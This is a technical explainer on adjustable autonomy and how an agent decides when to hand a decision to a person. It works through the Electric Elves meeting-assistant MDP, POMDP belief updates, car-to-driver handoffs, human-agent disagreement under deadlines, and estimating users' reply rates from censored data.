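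The cause of the improvement is less clear. The team designed the MDP after seeing the errors, and some of its features target them directly. The limit of three delays would have prevented the 50 postponements by itself, and a large penalty for wrong cancellations would have helped prevent the two cancelled meetings. Decision trees with the same two corrections might have done well too. Nobody ran such a version alongside the MDP, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from looking ahead and how much from fixing known faults.

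The users were also unusual because they included the people who built the system, who knew how it worked and judged whether its decisions were reasonable. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that user feedback is subjective, which makes it hard to tell whether a decision was the best one. The deployment does show that a busy research group could tolerate the MDP for months, which it couldn't do with the earlier version.

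### Problems outside the reward function

Eight years later, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues wrote a retrospective about what had gone wrong. The project began as a study of coordination between software agents, and they had not expected adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms to become research problems in their own right. They used the MDP to address adjustable autonomy. Its penalty for repeated delays also covers one social norm, but its reward function does not include privacy.

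Users felt that they had less privacy when their agents tracked them and continually posted their locations. The security of private information, such as credit card numbers for lunch orders, was another concern. Tracking is difficult to give up because location is Friday's main evidence about whether someone will arrive on time. In the running example of a user who might return to the desk, seeing the location raised expected utility by 1.0 compared with the best fixed strategy. If that user's discomfort with tracking outweighed this gain, a fixed strategy without tracking would be better, but the MDP cannot make this comparison.

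The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, now lists the project under the heading "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms".

A related application, the Travel Elves, monitored people's travel and went into use at DARPA, the American defense research agency. Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues write in *Beyond the Elves* (2008) that the deployment didn't go exactly as planned. It doesn't test the meeting MDP, because the task was different, but it is a reason not to assume that a system that suits its builders will suit another office.

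### Did Friday follow the best strategies?

Scerri and colleagues also checked whether the MDP chose the strategies that their utility formulas recommend. They calculated the expected utilities of A, H, HA and HDA for two kinds of meeting and three user locations, then looked at what the MDP did in each case. Waiting indefinitely (H) had a large negative value every time, and the MDP never chose it. The other results were:

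| Meeting | User's location | A | HA | HDA | The MDP's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, active participant | Office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small, active participant | Away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, active participant | Meeting room | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, passive participant | Office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, passive participant | Away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
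| Large, passive participant | Meeting room | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

If we ignore the initial delays, the MDP followed the highest-value strategy in every row, with A and HA tied in the fifth. Scerri and colleagues mention a slight discrepancy in the first row, but it isn't visible in their printed numbers.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because HA and HDA differ by 0.15 or less in three of the six rows, so a small change in the inputs could reverse their order. HA's advantage over deciding at once is much more solid, at more than 10 in every row except the fifth.

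Four of the six strategies begin by postponing the meeting twice, before Friday has asked anybody anything. The utility model can't produce such a strategy, because its strategies have to start by giving someone control. Scerri and colleagues explain the delays as a way to gain time and reduce uncertainty, since the user may turn up in the meantime. That makes sense when the user is away, but in the first row the user is in the office and would answer in five minutes on average. Friday still postpones the meeting twice before asking and once afterwards, using all three permitted delays. The other attendees would probably notice those postponements more than anything else Friday did.

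The comparison covers only cases in which the user stays in one place, because the utility model assumes this, and leaves out the cases in which an MDP is most useful. The two sets of results are also not independent, since the MDP implements the same model. If they agree, the translation from formulas to MDP was probably correct, but the formulas and the MDP could both still be wrong about how people in the office behave.

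The deployment logs give some separate evidence that one fixed strategy would not have been enough. The number of actions Friday took varied from meeting to meeting, even excluding waits. These counts include only the steps before somebody made the decision, so some planned strategies were longer.

### Replacing an MDP with three lines of code

The team first used an MDP for the auctions because it had worked for meetings. They then noticed that one auction was much like the next. The wait cost was the same because the meeting was the same, and differences in how quickly individuals sent their bids largely cancelled out across the group. Their model implied that a single strategy should be enough, so they wrote three lines of code for HA, in which the agent's decision quality rises with the number of bids. Then they ran both versions on the logs of three auctions and compared how much of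 the available time was left when each version closed the auction:

| Auction in 2000 | Bids | Time left with the MDP | Time left with HA |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | 9 | 25% | 26% |
| July 27 | 7 | 14% | 20% |
| August 3 | 8 | 29% | 23% |

The largest difference is six percentage points, or slightly less than six hours in a four-day auction. Scerri and colleagues attribute the differences to the MDP responding more closely to incoming bids. On July 27, the best bid came from the person who was willing but not capable. The MDP considers the quality of the best bid, so it probably kept the auction open longer because a better one might still arrive, while the three lines of code only counted bids. On August 3, the three lines of code would have kept the auction open longer than the MDP did, but the log doesn't show whether anyone would have bid in that extra time.

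The simplification was probably right, since the MDP changed the closing time by a few hours at most, though three auctions are a small sample. A designer can run a similar check before building anything, by calculating the best strategy for the fastest and slowest replies and the lowest and highest penalties for waiting that are likely to occur. If one strategy comes close to the best result in all of these cases, an MDP would improve the results very little.

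### Why Friday asks most often in the middle

To see how much the weights in the reward function matter, Scerri and colleagues varied one weight at a time, re-solved the meeting MDP for each value, and counted the states in which Friday's policy was to ask, postpone, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend.

The researchers first increased the penalty for delaying a meeting. As expected, Friday postponed in fewer states and announced in more states that the user wasn't coming. The number of states in which it asked the user rose at first and then fell, a pattern they had not seen in earlier work. Their explanation is that Friday can decide confidently when the penalty is very low, because postponing carries little risk, and when it is very high, because it can rule out postponing. It needs the user's help when the penalty is in between.

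The office example from the previous section, with its invented numbers, has the same peak. If only the penalty for a 15-minute delay changes, the results are:

| Penalty for the delay | Friday's best decision alone | Value of that decision | Value with the user's reply | Benefit of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Postpone | 29 | 38 | 9 |
| 2 | Postpone | 27 | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| 9 | Postpone or "will attend" | 20 | 35.3 | 15.3 |
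| 20 | "Will attend" | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| 30 | "Will attend" | 20 | 29 | 9 |

The benefit is greatest at a penalty of 9, where Friday's two best decisions are equally good and it has the most to gain from knowing which one is right. If waiting and interrupting the user cost 12 in total, Friday should ask only when the penalty is between about 4 and 20. (At high penalties it announces that the user will attend, whereas the deployed policy more often announced the opposite. In the example, colleagues give up after 15 minutes, which limits the harm if the user doesn't come.)

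When Scerri and colleagues increased the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, the number of requests again rose and then fell, but for a slightly different reason. When the penalty is low, Friday's errors do little harm, so it doesn't need the user. When the penalty is very high, Friday can't risk a slow reply and acts alone, even though its decision may be poor. In the office example, a reply has no benefit if the penalty is zero. The benefit grows until the penalty reaches about 5.8 per minute, then levels off at 27.4, because from that point Friday's best decision alone is to announce that the user isn't coming, so nobody waits. The harm from leaving the question open keeps growing with the penalty, so at some point asking is no longer worthwhile.

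The higher waiting cost also made Friday postpone more often, but only if the meeting had already been delayed twice. A third delay normally has a very large penalty, so it became worthwhile only when keeping people waiting in the meeting room was even worse.

The policy was least stable under changes to the value of a meeting without the user. This weight affects both how much the team gains from Friday's most important announcements and how good Friday's own decisions are. How much an error in the weight matters depends on the range it falls in. In the office example, a meeting without the user is worth 10, and raising this to 30 changes neither Friday's best decision nor the benefit of asking. Above about 34, Friday should stop postponing and announce that the user won't attend. The benefit of a reply then falls from 10.4 to almost nothing as the meeting's value rises to 49.

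Scerri and colleagues also varied the average reply time and the cost of contacting the user. Friday asked more often when replies were quick or the contact cost was low, and never asked when replies were slow enough. They explain that the change was fairly sudden because the gap between the user's decision quality and Friday's often falls within a small range, so as replies get slower, the expected wait cost exceeds the gap in many states at about the same point.

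Small changes to the weights the team used in the office had little effect on the policy. This is reassuring for Electric Elves, but Scerri and colleagues warn that another application could fall in one of the unstable ranges. They also varied the reward weights one at a time, so the tests don't cover errors in several weights at once. Counting the states in which the policy changed also ignores how often each state occurs. A change in five states that come up at every meeting could affect users more than a change in 200 states that never occur.

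### The effect of users' rules

The last experiment on the meeting MDP measured how much the users' own rules narrow the choice of policies. Scerri and colleagues combined all the users' rules into a set of ten and added them one at a time. They did this in five different orders and averaged the results.

With all ten rules in force, the algorithm could discard 1,180 of the 2,760 states in this version of the MDP. In the remaining states, the average number of permitted actions fell from 3.3 to 2.5. The logarithm of the number of possible policies fell by half, which means that the number lost about half of its digits. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that it still had several hundred digits. The rules therefore didn't come close to determining what Friday should do, and no single user was able or willing to supply all ten.

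With fewer states and actions, producing a policy, including working out the consequences of the rules, also took 28% less time. In the largest of three expanded versions, which had 4,400 states because it divided time more finely, it took 53% less. The speedup mattered more in 2000 than it would now, since an MDP of this size is no longer much work to solve. The experiment didn't measure how much the rules reduced expected utility, or whether users preferred the resulting policies. Those questions matter more than speed for a user whose rules might interact badly, as they did in the example of the 11:45 meeting.

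### A comparison with neglected robots

To see whether their model applied outside the office, Scerri and colleagues compared it with work on remotely controlled robots. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (2001), Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues describe a system that lets one person operate several robots. While the operator attends to one robot, the others become less effective the longer they are neglected. How quickly they decline depends on the control mode. A robot that the operator steers with a joystick can be very effective but fails almost immediately without attention. A fully autonomous robot can do less, but neglect doesn't affect it. In the two modes between these, the operator either sets waypoints for the robot to follow or marks regions of interest and lets the robot find its own way.

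Scerri and colleagues wrote each mode as a strategy. Joystick control is H, and full autonomy is A. Waypoints are also H, but with a lower wait cost and slightly lower decision quality, because the operator gives less frequent and less detailed guidance. Marking regions is HDH, where D is the robot's ability to choose its own waypoints when the operator doesn't supply any. They lowered the response rate to represent neglect and plotted each strategy's expected utility. The curves had the same general shapes as the robot paper's curves, which Scerri and colleagues described as experimental results.

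Goodrich and colleagues present their curves as the behavior they expect from each mode, and they were still planning the experiments to measure the effect of neglect. The agreement with Scerri and colleagues' curves is therefore between two theoretical accounts, and much of it follows from the definitions. The curve for A is flat because A doesn't depend on the operator, and the curve for H falls because H does. The curves in between depend on the wait costs and decision qualities that Scerri and colleagues assigned to those modes.

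In the first experiment Goodrich and colleagues planned, an operator would steer a robot around the top floor of their building while counting down from 3,653 by sevens. Repeating the experiment in each control mode could show the levels of neglect at which one mode becomes better than another. The strategy model could predict those levels in advance, and checking the predictions would be a much harder test of the model than matching the general shape of a curve.

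## When the user's state is hidden or the answer may be wrong

The meeting MDP treats the user's reported location and every reply as correct. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, allows for errors in both. It has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP, but the agent can't see which state it is in. Instead it receives observations, and the model includes P(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

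The agent keeps a belief b, which gives every state s a probability b(s). After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum over the old states s gives the probability that the action led to s′. The agent multiplies this by the probability of the observation if the state is now s′, then divides by the total of these products over all states so that the new probabilities add up to one.

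The belief summarizes everything in the agent's history that helps to predict the future. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, with its own Bellman equation:

V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) · R(s, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

Here the first sum runs over states and the second over observations.

### Silence as evidence

Suppose that in the running example Friday has no location data and considers its user equally likely to be at the desk or on the handheld. It asks, and ten minutes pass without a reply. A user at the desk stays silent that long with probability 0.135, and a user on the handheld with probability 0.846. The probability that the user is on the handheld is now

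0.5 · 0.846 / (0.5 · 0.846 + 0.5 · 0.135) = 0.86

The expected response rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the belief. It starts at 0.108 per minute and has fallen to 0.042 after ten minutes. The stopping rule then compares the gain from waiting another minute with its cost:

| Minutes of silence | Probability of the handheld | Response rate per minute | Gain from another minute | Cost of another minute |
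|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.108 | 3.25 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.069 | 2.07 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.042 | 1.26 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.021 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.996 | 0.017 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 39 | 0.999 | 0.017 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Friday should act at about minute 39, as it would if it knew that the user was on the handheld. This plan has an expected utility of 35.5. If Friday could see the user's location, it would wait until minute 64 for a user at the desk, but that would add only about 0.005 to the expected utility. Only about one in 2,500 desk users is still silent at minute 39, so knowing the location would rarely change Friday's decision.

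The update matters much more than the sensor. If Friday kept using the starting rate of 0.108, it would wait until about minute 58, and the plan would be worth only 31.8.

Friday learns the user's location mostly from the lack of a response, for two reasons. The response rates at the two locations differ by a factor of twelve, so a few minutes of silence distinguish them well. Friday also loses almost nothing by waiting those few minutes.

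### When a sensor is worth more

If interruptions carry a high penalty, learning from the lack of a reply comes too late to help, because Friday has already interrupted the user. Suppose the penalty is 15 whether the user is at the desk or on the handheld. Before the penalty, asking gains 29.9 at the desk and 11.4 on the handheld, so it is worthwhile only at the desk. Without a location sensor, Friday should ask everyone, for an expected utility of 20.5. With one, it would ask only the users at their desks and get 22.4, so the sensor is worth 1.8. The sensor's value peaks at about 4.6, when the penalty is close to 21 and asking a user whose location is unknown is barely worthwhile.

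With the penalty of 15, a sensor that reports the wrong location 10% of the time is worth about 0.9, half as much as a perfect one. Friday would ask when the sensor reported the desk and act alone otherwise, so it would make the wrong choice one time in ten.

Early deadlines have a similar effect. With the faster wait cost of 0.2 · exp(0.2t), Friday should act after about 15 minutes if it can't see the location. By then 5% of desk users are still silent, and knowing the location would be worth about 0.6. If the wait cost is 1 per minute from the start, knowing the location is worth 3.8. With a location sensor, Friday would decide at once for users on the handheld, instead of spending up to 13 minutes finding out where they are.

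The value of seeing the user's location also depends on whether the user moves. In the earlier example where users on the handheld sometimes returned to their desks, seeing the location was worth 1.0, because the agent can infer little about where the user is now from silence in the first half hour.

### Why hidden states make planning expensive

The running example is easy to solve because it continues only while the user is silent. Friday has one possible belief for each minute since it asked, so a model with the location hidden needs no more states than the MDP with 90 one-minute steps. A noisy location reading every minute would add more possible beliefs. If the user can move, the order of the readings also matters, so ten minutes of readings with two possible values could leave Friday with any of 1,024 beliefs.

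A POMDP policy has to give an action for every possible sequence of observations. With two actions, two observations and five steps, a policy contains 31 choices, so there are over two billion possible policies. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) cites proofs that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

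The Electric Elves group turned to POMDPs for this kind of assistant a few years after the deployment. At the time, approximate methods for solving POMDPs gave only loose guarantees of quality, and exact methods were very slow (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, *Conflicts in teamwork*, 2005). Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe sped up two of the fastest exact methods by ignoring beliefs that the agent could never have (*Exploiting Belief Bounds*, 2005).

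Suppose Friday is unsure of its starting belief and puts the probability of the handheld somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. That probability must be between 0.73 and 0.94 after ten minutes of silence, and above 0.99 after 30 minutes. An exact algorithm compares plans at every possible belief and discards those that are never the best. The bounds let it also discard a plan that is best only if the user is probably at the desk after half an hour of silence, so it spends no more time on that plan's consequences.

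Varakantham and colleagues calculated such bounds for each step in advance. Tambe and colleagues report that this sped up the computation by orders of magnitude on meeting scheduling and task management problems. The speedup depends on knowing roughly where the process starts and how it develops, as an assistant usually does with a meeting. It would be smaller for a user who could move anywhere at any time, because more beliefs would stay possible. The comparison measured only computing time, not whether people would prefer the resulting decisions.

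Later methods are approximate but use a related restriction. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) concentrates on beliefs the agent could reach while acting optimally. This set is usually much smaller than the set of all reachable beliefs, but the program has to estimate it as it runs because the optimal policy isn't known in advance.

### Handing a car to its driver

In the office, Friday can always make the decision itself, even if it decides poorly. A car approaching a road it can't drive on doesn't have that option, and its driver may be looking at a phone. Drivers also need time to take in the situation before they can steer safely. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) cites a study which found that drivers who don't look across a curve five to eight seconds before reaching it fail to slow down enough.

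*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) divides the problem into two levels. The lower level is a POMDP for a single attempt to hand over control. Its state includes the time remaining, the last message to the driver and the driver's condition, which the car can observe only through noisy sensors. At each step, the car can send another message or abort the attempt and pull over. Under a good policy, the car becomes more insistent as time runs out but avoids annoying a driver who is already responding.

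Solving this POMDP gives the probability that a transfer succeeds in each situation. The upper level uses these probabilities to plan the route. It records who is driving at each point and treats a transfer as an action that may fail. The current driver stays in control until the transfer succeeds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one route takes 30 minutes but the driver must take over at an exit, and that a failed transfer adds 15 minutes because the car has to pull over. Another route takes 33 minutes on roads the car can handle alone. If the transfer succeeds 95% of the time, the first route takes 30.8 minutes on average, and the car should take it. If the driver is distracted and the success rate is 70%, the average rises to 34.5 minutes, and the car should take the other route. The route planner needs only the probability of success, so it doesn't have to track beliefs about the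 driver.

This division also limits the computation needed for planning. A designer can solve the small POMDPs in advance, and the upper level is then a stochastic shortest path problem, an MDP in which the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. In the full version of the paper, Wray and colleagues tested the combined model on road data from ten cities.

The model also includes a safety condition. A state is live if whoever is in control is able to act there, and a policy is strong if it guarantees that the system stays in live states. Zilberstein had defined a strong system as one that stays safe as long as people respond eventually, even if they respond late or make mistakes. For a car, that guarantee depends on being able to abort every transfer safely. Wray and colleagues assume this is possible, but pulling over might not be safe on a bridge with no hard shoulder. The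 model's transition function gives zero probability to a change of control that the plan didn't request, so it leaves out a driver who grabs the wheel.

A car can also learn about its driver by asking questions. In *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues built a POMDP in which the driver's attention is hidden and a missing answer counts as an observation. When the car can't identify an object on the road, it asks the driver. It can also ask about an object it has already recognized, to check whether the driver is paying attention or to draw attention back to the road.

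They tested this with 39 people in an online driving game. Solving arithmetic problems while playing slowed people's answers by 364 milliseconds on average and reduced the share of correct answers by 7%. People doing arithmetic answered a necessary question 154 milliseconds sooner if the car had asked an unnecessary one about the previous object ten seconds earlier. Without the arithmetic, the extra question made no significant difference. In simulations with a model fitted to these data, a learned policy for asking extra questions raised the share of correct answers by about 5.4%.

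Those simulated drivers react to questions the way people did in a ten-minute game, but real drivers might start to ignore questions they recognized as unnecessary. The experiment does show that a question may change the hidden state it measures, so it can't always be treated as a passive sensor. A POMDP can represent this effect by letting the transition probabilities depend on whether the agent asked.

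### People as fallible observers

An answer is an observation too, and may be wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues applied this to a robot that gets lost in an office building and asks the people who work there where it is. Each person tells the robot its location but not what to do next. The model describes a person by an availability α, an accuracy η and a cost of asking λ. If the robot asks, the possible results are:

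- no answer, with probability 1 − α
- the correct location, with probability α · η
- a wrong location, with probability α · (1 − η)

Someone with an availability of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.9 therefore gives the right answer 63% of the time, a wrong one 7% of the time and no answer 30% of the time. The robot incurs the penalty λ only if the person answers, because the model assumes that people aren't bothered by requests they don't respond to. In Electric Elves, by contrast, Friday incurred the penalty for interrupting its user as soon as it asked.

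Rosenthal and colleagues point out that people differ from noisy sensors, whose errors a robot can average out by taking several readings. If three readings were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But a person asked the same question three times will probably give the same answer each time, and someone who is out of the office will still be out a second later. So if nobody answers, their robot chooses the best action that doesn't involve asking.

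Their small test problem shows that a missing answer can still be useful. The robot heads for one of two offices, reaches the intended one 75% of the time and the other 25%, and can't tell which it has reached. Its next move gains 10 points if it is right about where it is and loses 10 if it is wrong. It can first ask the occupant, and loses 1 point if the occupant answers. In one of their settings, the occupant of the first office answers 70% of the time, the occupant of the second answers 40% of the time, and their answers are always correct.

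If the robot doesn't ask, either route is worth 5. If it asks, heading for the first office is worth 6.4 and heading for the second is worth 8.0, even though the second office's occupant answers less often. When the robot heads for the second office and gets no answer, there is an 86% chance that it has arrived there, because the occupant of the first office would probably have replied. When it heads for the first office and gets no answer, there is only a 60% chance that it has arrived there.

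For a more realistic case, Rosenthal and colleagues modeled part of their own building, with 37 offices and availability data from an earlier study. The resulting policy was to avoid the shortest route and take a longer one where more people were available to help. They infer that this would lead to more successful trips. That is plausible, but their evidence is the planned route, not a count of trips by a robot.

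The model is still a POMDP, so solving it exactly is hard. But it has fewer states than a model that represents each person as a separate agent, which has to multiply the robot's states by the possible states of everyone the robot might ask. This model adds only a few fixed numbers for each person. Because these numbers are fixed, it can't represent someone who is busy all morning and free in the afternoon. The designer must also know the numbers in advance, unless the robot can learn them as it works.

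People may also suggest an action instead of describing the state. *Collaborative decision making using action suggestions* shows how an agent can treat such a suggestion as an observation. The agent assumes that the suggester is trying to help, and uses its own policy to estimate how likely they would be to suggest that action in each state. It then updates its belief about the state and chooses its own action, so a suggestion can change its decision without the agent having to follow or reject it outright.

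In the running example, suppose that Friday considers it 65% likely that the user will attend, but the user replies that they won't. If users are right 95% of the time, the probability that the user will attend falls to

0.65 · 0.05 / (0.65 · 0.05 + 0.35 · 0.95) = 0.089

Friday should accept the answer, although there is about a 9% chance that it is wrong. If users were right only 60% of the time, the answer would lower the probability of attendance only to 0.55, so Friday should still announce that the user will attend. It would then make the same announcement whatever the user replied, so asking would have no value.

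### Disagreement under a deadline

Every strategy so far ends with the first decision, and the team carries it out even if the agent has good reason to think it is wrong. Schurr and colleagues criticize earlier planning for adjustable autonomy, including the Electric Elves MDP, for assuming that human decisions are infallible. In their disaster simulations, a human commander sees the whole city and each fire engine agent knows its own surroundings, so either may have information the other lacks.

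The RIAACT model adds a step between making a decision and carrying it out. If the human decides and the agents expect the decision to do substantial harm, the team can carry it out anyway or try to resolve the disagreement first. The same choice arises if the agents decide and the human objects. Resolving a disagreement takes an uncertain amount of time, and the team gets no reward if it misses the deadline.

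Such a decision may depend on a few seconds, and dividing time into steps that short would create too many states. Schurr and colleagues therefore used Boyan and Littman's continuous-time approach, with a newer and faster algorithm. The model has only seven basic states, and every action has its own distribution of durations.

In a small test, a decision by the agents is worth 6 if the human agrees with it and 5 if not. Resolving a disagreement takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. Trying to resolve one is worthwhile only if the chance of finishing in time is above five in six, so about 14 seconds must remain, plus a moment to carry out the decision. The policy Schurr and colleagues computed has a threshold of 14.8 seconds. If the human has control but hasn't decided when 3.6 seconds remain, the best policy is to transfer the decision to the agents, who are faster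 but less accurate.

The paper gives the human's decision a value of 6 if the agents agree with it and 7.5 if they don't. These numbers are probably swapped, because the policy tries to resolve disagreements over human decisions, and doing so would reduce the reward if the numbers were correct.

Schurr and colleagues then tested the model in their disaster simulator, with six fire engine agents and a simulated human whose decision the agents disputed. The fires would spread out of control after 8.7 seconds. They compared RIAACT with two fixed rules, always accepting the human's decision and always rejecting it, for five distributions of the time needed to resolve the disagreement. Averaged over 50 runs, RIAACT saved more buildings than either rule, but its advantage shrank as resolution became slower.

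We would expect this given the deadline. The chance of resolving the disagreement within 8.7 seconds is almost 100% for the fastest of the five distributions and about 5% for the slowest. Schurr and colleagues report a statistically significant difference even in the slowest case, but successful resolutions can explain little of it. They also assumed a 50% chance that an objection from the agents was useful. Agents that raised many false alarms would waste the limited time available.

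A later paper from the project, *Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time critical domains* (2009), lets the team interrupt an action at any moment. This should make trying to resolve a disagreement less risky, because the team can break off the discussion while it still has time to carry out the original decision.

RIAACT takes less computation to solve than a POMDP because it has no beliefs. The agents can see whether they disagree with the human, and the model gives each case a fixed average reward. But they can agree with the human on a wrong decision, and when they disagree, they can't tell from that alone who is wrong. In the running example, if the user's errors and Friday's are independent, they disagree in 36.5% of cases, and the user is right in 91% of those.

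A perfect way to settle each disagreement would therefore gain at most 8.9, since correcting a wrong announcement is worth 100 to the team. If it took ten minutes, Friday should use it after a reply at minute 5, because the extra wait would lose the team only 0.3. After a reply at minute 50, the wait would lose 25.5, so Friday should accept the user's answer.

### Users who refuse to hand over control

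Taking back control can also fail. Friday can send an announcement without its user's cooperation, but a person may resist a robot that tries to correct their steering. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) treat the person's willingness to comply as a hidden state.

In their game, a person steers a robot across a frozen lake, an eight-by-eight grid with holes and slippery squares. Fog hides part of the grid from the person, and both the person and the robot sometimes misjudge which squares are slippery. Each time the person selects a move, the robot can carry it out, interrupt it or replace it with another, and may explain why. The person can then accept or oppose the robot's choice.

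The robot represents the person's compliance as the probability μ that they will accept an intervention. It starts with a beta distribution over μ, which is very simple to update after each response. If the robot starts with every value of μ equally likely, the expected value is 0.5, and after three acceptances and one refusal it is 4/6, or 0.67. Natarajan and colleagues use a set of such distributions rather than one. The robot can then avoid intervening when the person would probably undo the correction, and intervene more readily when the person tends to accept.

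A full Bayesian model would require far too much computation because it would treat every transition and observation probability as unknown. With only 64 states, five actions and four observations, it would have to maintain beliefs about 21,760 parameters. Natarajan and colleagues instead assume that the robot knows how moves work on the lake, and have it maintain a belief only about compliance. To choose an action, the robot simulates many possible continuations from the current situation, concentrating on the promising ones. This spreads the computation across the game, but the robot has to search again at every move.

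In two studies, with 30 and 28 people, preferences and team performance varied with how the robot intervened, and the adaptive method significantly improved performance, trust in the robot and how likeable people found it. The studies support adapting to each person in a short game in which the model of the world is correct. They are weaker evidence for adapting in workplaces, where a refusal may have consequences long after the interaction ends.

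People may also comply more in some circumstances than in others, or one operator may replace another. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) addresses this by letting the model of the operator depend on a changing context, which can represent several operators.

The simplification that makes Natarajan and colleagues' method fast also discards information. A person may refuse a correction out of distrust, or because they can see a slippery square that the robot has missed. Both refusals lower the robot's estimate of compliance equally, without changing its belief about the lake. The method for action suggestions would use the refusal as evidence about the lake, but it assumes that the person is trying to help. A robot that allowed for both explanations would need a joint belief about the person and the lake, so planning would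 again require more computation.

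## Learning how the user responds and how good the agent is

In practice, Friday has to use past decisions to estimate the user's response rate and the quality of its own decisions. Some errors in these estimates do much more harm than others.

### What wrong estimates cost

With a wrong estimate, Friday follows a plan that would suit a different situation. In the running example, this has the following results:

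| User's location | Friday's mistake | Takes control back after | Expected utility | With correct estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld | Expects a reply in 5 minutes on average, not 60 | 64 minutes | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| Desk | Expects a reply in 60 minutes on average, not 5 | 39 minutes | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Handheld | Rates its own decisions at −15, not 15 | 46 minutes | 25.5 | 26.3 |
| Handheld | Rates them at 35 | 28 minutes | 25.0 | 26.3 |
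| Handheld | Rates them at 44 | 5 minutes | 17.3 | 26.3 |

If Friday expects a quick reply from a user who is on the handheld, it does worse than if it had decided at once, which is worth 14.9. If it expects a slow reply from a user who is at the desk, it loses only about 0.01. Both mistakes shift the time for taking control back by 25 minutes. On the handheld, Friday waits too long. The wait cost rises from 5 to 60 between minutes 39 and 64, and 34% of users still haven't replied by minute 64. At the desk, Friday gives up too early, but this almost never matters because almost every user has replied by minute 39.

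Overrating its own decisions also throws off Friday's timing more than underrating them by a similar amount. If Friday rates its decisions 30 too low, the gap between Q_H and Q_A doubles from 30 to 60, and it waits only seven minutes too long. If it rates them 29 too high, the gap halves almost five times, from 30 to 1, and it stops waiting 34 minutes too early.

At the desk, with a rating of 44, Friday still waits 30 minutes and loses less than 0.1. But a rating of 46 ranks Friday above the user, so it never asks and gets 14.9 instead of 44.8.

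Wrongly expecting a slow reply does little harm only because the penalty for waiting starts low. In the two-state example, where the penalty was 1 for every minute, an agent that mistook a user at the desk for one on the handheld would act at once and get 15, when waiting was worth 39.5.

### Reply times when some questions get no answer

Suppose Friday still uses the old five-minute timeout and has asked users on the handheld 100 questions. About eight questions got a reply in time. Averaging their reply times gives an estimate of 2.5 minutes, but the true average is 60. Users at the desk who reply within five minutes take 2.1 minutes on average, so reply times for answered questions are almost the same on the handheld and at the desk.

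An agent that used the 2.5-minute figure would wait 71 minutes for a user on the handheld, with an expected utility of about −8. Counting each silence as a reply after five minutes doesn't help much, since it gives an average of 4.8 minutes.

The unanswered questions do contain information, because each one shows that a user was silent for at least five minutes. Statisticians call such observations censored. With a constant response rate h and r replies, multiplying together f(t) for each reply and S(t) for each silence gives

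h^r · exp(−h · total waiting time)

This is largest when

h = r / total waiting time

The total includes the time Friday spent on unanswered questions. Here it is about 480 minutes, and dividing by eight replies gives the correct average reply time of 60 minutes.

With only eight replies, the estimate has a standard error of about 35%, but an error of this size moves the best time to take control back by only about three minutes.

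Assuming a constant rate is a bigger worry. Friday has never waited longer than five minutes, so we can't tell from its records what happens later. If the other 92 users would never have replied, waiting until minute 39 would be worth only 12.8, compared with 17.2 for H(5)A. A designer can drop the assumption by estimating the rate for each minute separately, dividing the replies in that minute by the number of questions still open, but this gives no estimate beyond the longest wait.

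A simple remedy is to leave the question on the user's screen after Friday has decided, and record when the user answers. The answer comes too late for that meeting, but it shows how long the user would have taken. But the user then spends time on a question that no longer matters.

The formula also assumes that Friday's reason for giving up has nothing to do with how soon the user would have replied. If Friday gives up earlier whenever the calendar shows that the user is busy, its records contain too little waiting time from slow users, and the estimated rate will be too high. Keeping separate records for when users are busy and when they are free reduces this bias.

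Old records may also be misleading. Zilberstein notes that models of human behavior must be based largely on experience, but that people's competence changes as they learn. An agent should therefore give recent replies more weight, although this makes its estimate noisier.

### Checking the agent's own decisions

Before asking, Friday can record what it would have announced, then compare this with the user's answer to estimate Q_A. In the running example, the two agree 63.5% of the time. If Friday treats the user as always right, it estimates its decision quality at 13.5, slightly below the true value of 15, because the user is wrong in 5% of cases. The standard error of this estimate is about 11 after 20 answers and about 5 after 100.

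The choice of questions can cause a larger error. Suppose Friday is right about 90% of routine meetings and 40% of unusual ones, and that half of all meetings are routine. If it asks only about the unusual ones, it will measure an accuracy of 40%, which corresponds to a decision quality of −10. This estimate is correct for unusual meetings but far too low for routine ones. Friday therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of meeting, based on data from that kind.

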